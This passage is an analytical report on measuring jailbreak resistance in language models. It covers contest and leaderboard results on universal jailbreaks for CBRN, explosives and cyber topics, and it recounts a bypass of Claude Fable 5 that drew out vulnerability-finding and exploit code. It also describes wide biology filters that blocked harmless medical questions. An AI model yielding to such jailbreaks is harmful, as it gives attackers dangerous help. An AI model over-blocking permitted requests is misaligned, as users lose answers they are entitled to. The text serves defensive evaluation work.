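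Davies adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. If the Institute's experts had better methods by the time they tested the newer system, the fortyfold increase understates how much the defences improved. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier test took seven hours, but it involved a different model and topic, so the similar times do not show that progress has stopped.

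### Contests and public leaderboards

A public contest attracts far more attackers than a government team has, and their ideas are more varied. AISI and Gray Swan ran the Agent Security Challenge, in which people attacked a range of models. Scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the differences in how well the models resisted, so developers can't expect greater capability alone to make a model resistant to attacks. Davies thinks the larger gains came from developers who invested specifically in safeguards.

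Contests also show which attacks work on several models. Gray Swan kept 1,130 such attacks for later testing. FAR.AI took a more systematic approach in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided jailbreaks into 67 techniques, most of them public, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts against four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

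| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the last two costs as rounded lower limits. An attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

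Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have stored 100 million combinations, so the zeros are good evidence that a defence can cover known techniques without having seen every mixture of them. The results for Grok and Gemini show that this doesn't happen automatically. Against those two models, the experts mostly did better by concentrating on weak points that random search had already exposed. The experts' success rates across models and topics had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of random search.

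Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched the popular public jailbreaks, so they wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms instead of copying the originals word for word. Many of the new prompts worked. We would expect this if some developers had blocked particular wordings but not the tactic behind them. However, the researchers did not run the original prompts for comparison, so the test cannot show how much the patches had achieved.

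Grok also improved unevenly. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

FAR.AI fixed all these attacks in advance and left out methods that revise an attack after seeing the model's response. Such methods matter most against the better-defended models. According to *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), fixed disguises almost always failed against these two models, and most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models with a zero in FAR.AI's table, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks, so a perfect score against recombined old techniques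 did not guarantee protection against a new attack.

### Attempts and successes that nobody records

The organisers of a bounty can use their logs to estimate how many hours people spent on attacks. In ordinary traffic, the developer doesn't know which failed requests were attacks or how long each attacker worked on them. The logs also leave out practice on other models. A month with few successful jailbreaks could mean that the safeguards improved or that skilled people were busy elsewhere.

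Logs of deployed systems also omit successful attacks that nobody notices, and these are likely to be the unfamiliar ones. Suppose that in one month people succeed 1,000 times with familiar jailbreaks and 100 times with new ones. If the developer notices 90% of the familiar successes and 10% of the new ones, the log will contain 900 familiar successes and 10 new ones. New jailbreaks will then make up about 1% of the logged successes, compared with about 9% of all successes. A developer who estimated the missing mass from this log would underestimate it, and training the classifier on the log would mostly repeat what it had already learned.

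Comparing the results of two detection methods gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose one method finds 80 successful attacks, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's 80. If it also found half of all the attacks, there were 100 in total. The two lists contain 90 different attacks, so both methods missed ten. This estimate is reliable only if the methods make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers of the same kind rated attacks more similarly than a classifier and a probe did. Two similar classifiers would therefore tend to miss the same attacks, and the estimate would be too low.

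It is also hard to tell which change made a new system safer, because developers usually change the model and its filters together. To isolate the effect of a larger attack collection, a developer could train one classifier on the old collection and another on the larger one, use each to protect the same model, and pay equally skilled people to attack both. Both classifiers would need the same rate of false blocks. None of the field tests described here included this comparison.

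### Claude Fable 5: a bypass and a patch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government testers, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic said somebody probably would eventually.

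On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

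The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the technique worked but disputes that it was dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Thousands of hours of testing had not prevented a narrow bypass within days, but the bypass was much less serious than the universal jailbreak the testers had been looking for.

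Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure measures the success rate of an old attack, which is the easiest of the four quantities to improve. It shows that Anthropic could patch a known technique in under three weeks, much as we would expect from the *Rapid Response* experiment. It does not measure how often new techniques succeed or how much harder they have become to find.

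Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These requests resembled the ones in the report. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that they considered both versions extraordinarily strong. Success rates for new attacks on the two versions would be better evidence of what the patch achieved.

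Other reports of bypasses are less certain. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that people got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days of the launch. An AI researcher also claimed on social media to have jailbroken the model, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post showed only that the model could be coaxed past its own refusals. The separate classifiers for the most dangerous topics would still have been running. The exchange doesn't establish that the researcher got past them, so the claim doesn't belong in the same count as the Amazon report.

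Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and find. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Each would add one to a monthly count of jailbreaks. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks in Fable 5, which may by itself raise the count.

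### Biology requests and the cost of wide filters

A developer can compensate for attacks it hasn't seen by blocking more than it needs to. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a disguised harmful request has to look very safe to get through. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

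For biology, Anthropic went much further and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A filter that wide needs few examples of attacks, because it barely has to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. But it also blocked people's questions about their symptoms or laboratory results. Fable 5 passed blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so users usually still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

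On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their research.

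A change like this can reduce false blocks in two ways. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones, which helps users without helping attackers. Or it may block less overall, in which case some disguised harmful requests will probably get through too. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful content, but the announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the change. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better accuracy and how much from blocking less.

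Even a small rate of false blocks affects many people on a large service. Out of ten million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.38% would block 38,000, and a rate of 0.05% would block 5,000. If only ten real attacks arrive that day, nearly all the blocked requests are harmless. A developer who widens the filter after each new jailbreak blocks more harmless requests each time, unless better training data or a better classifier offsets the increase.
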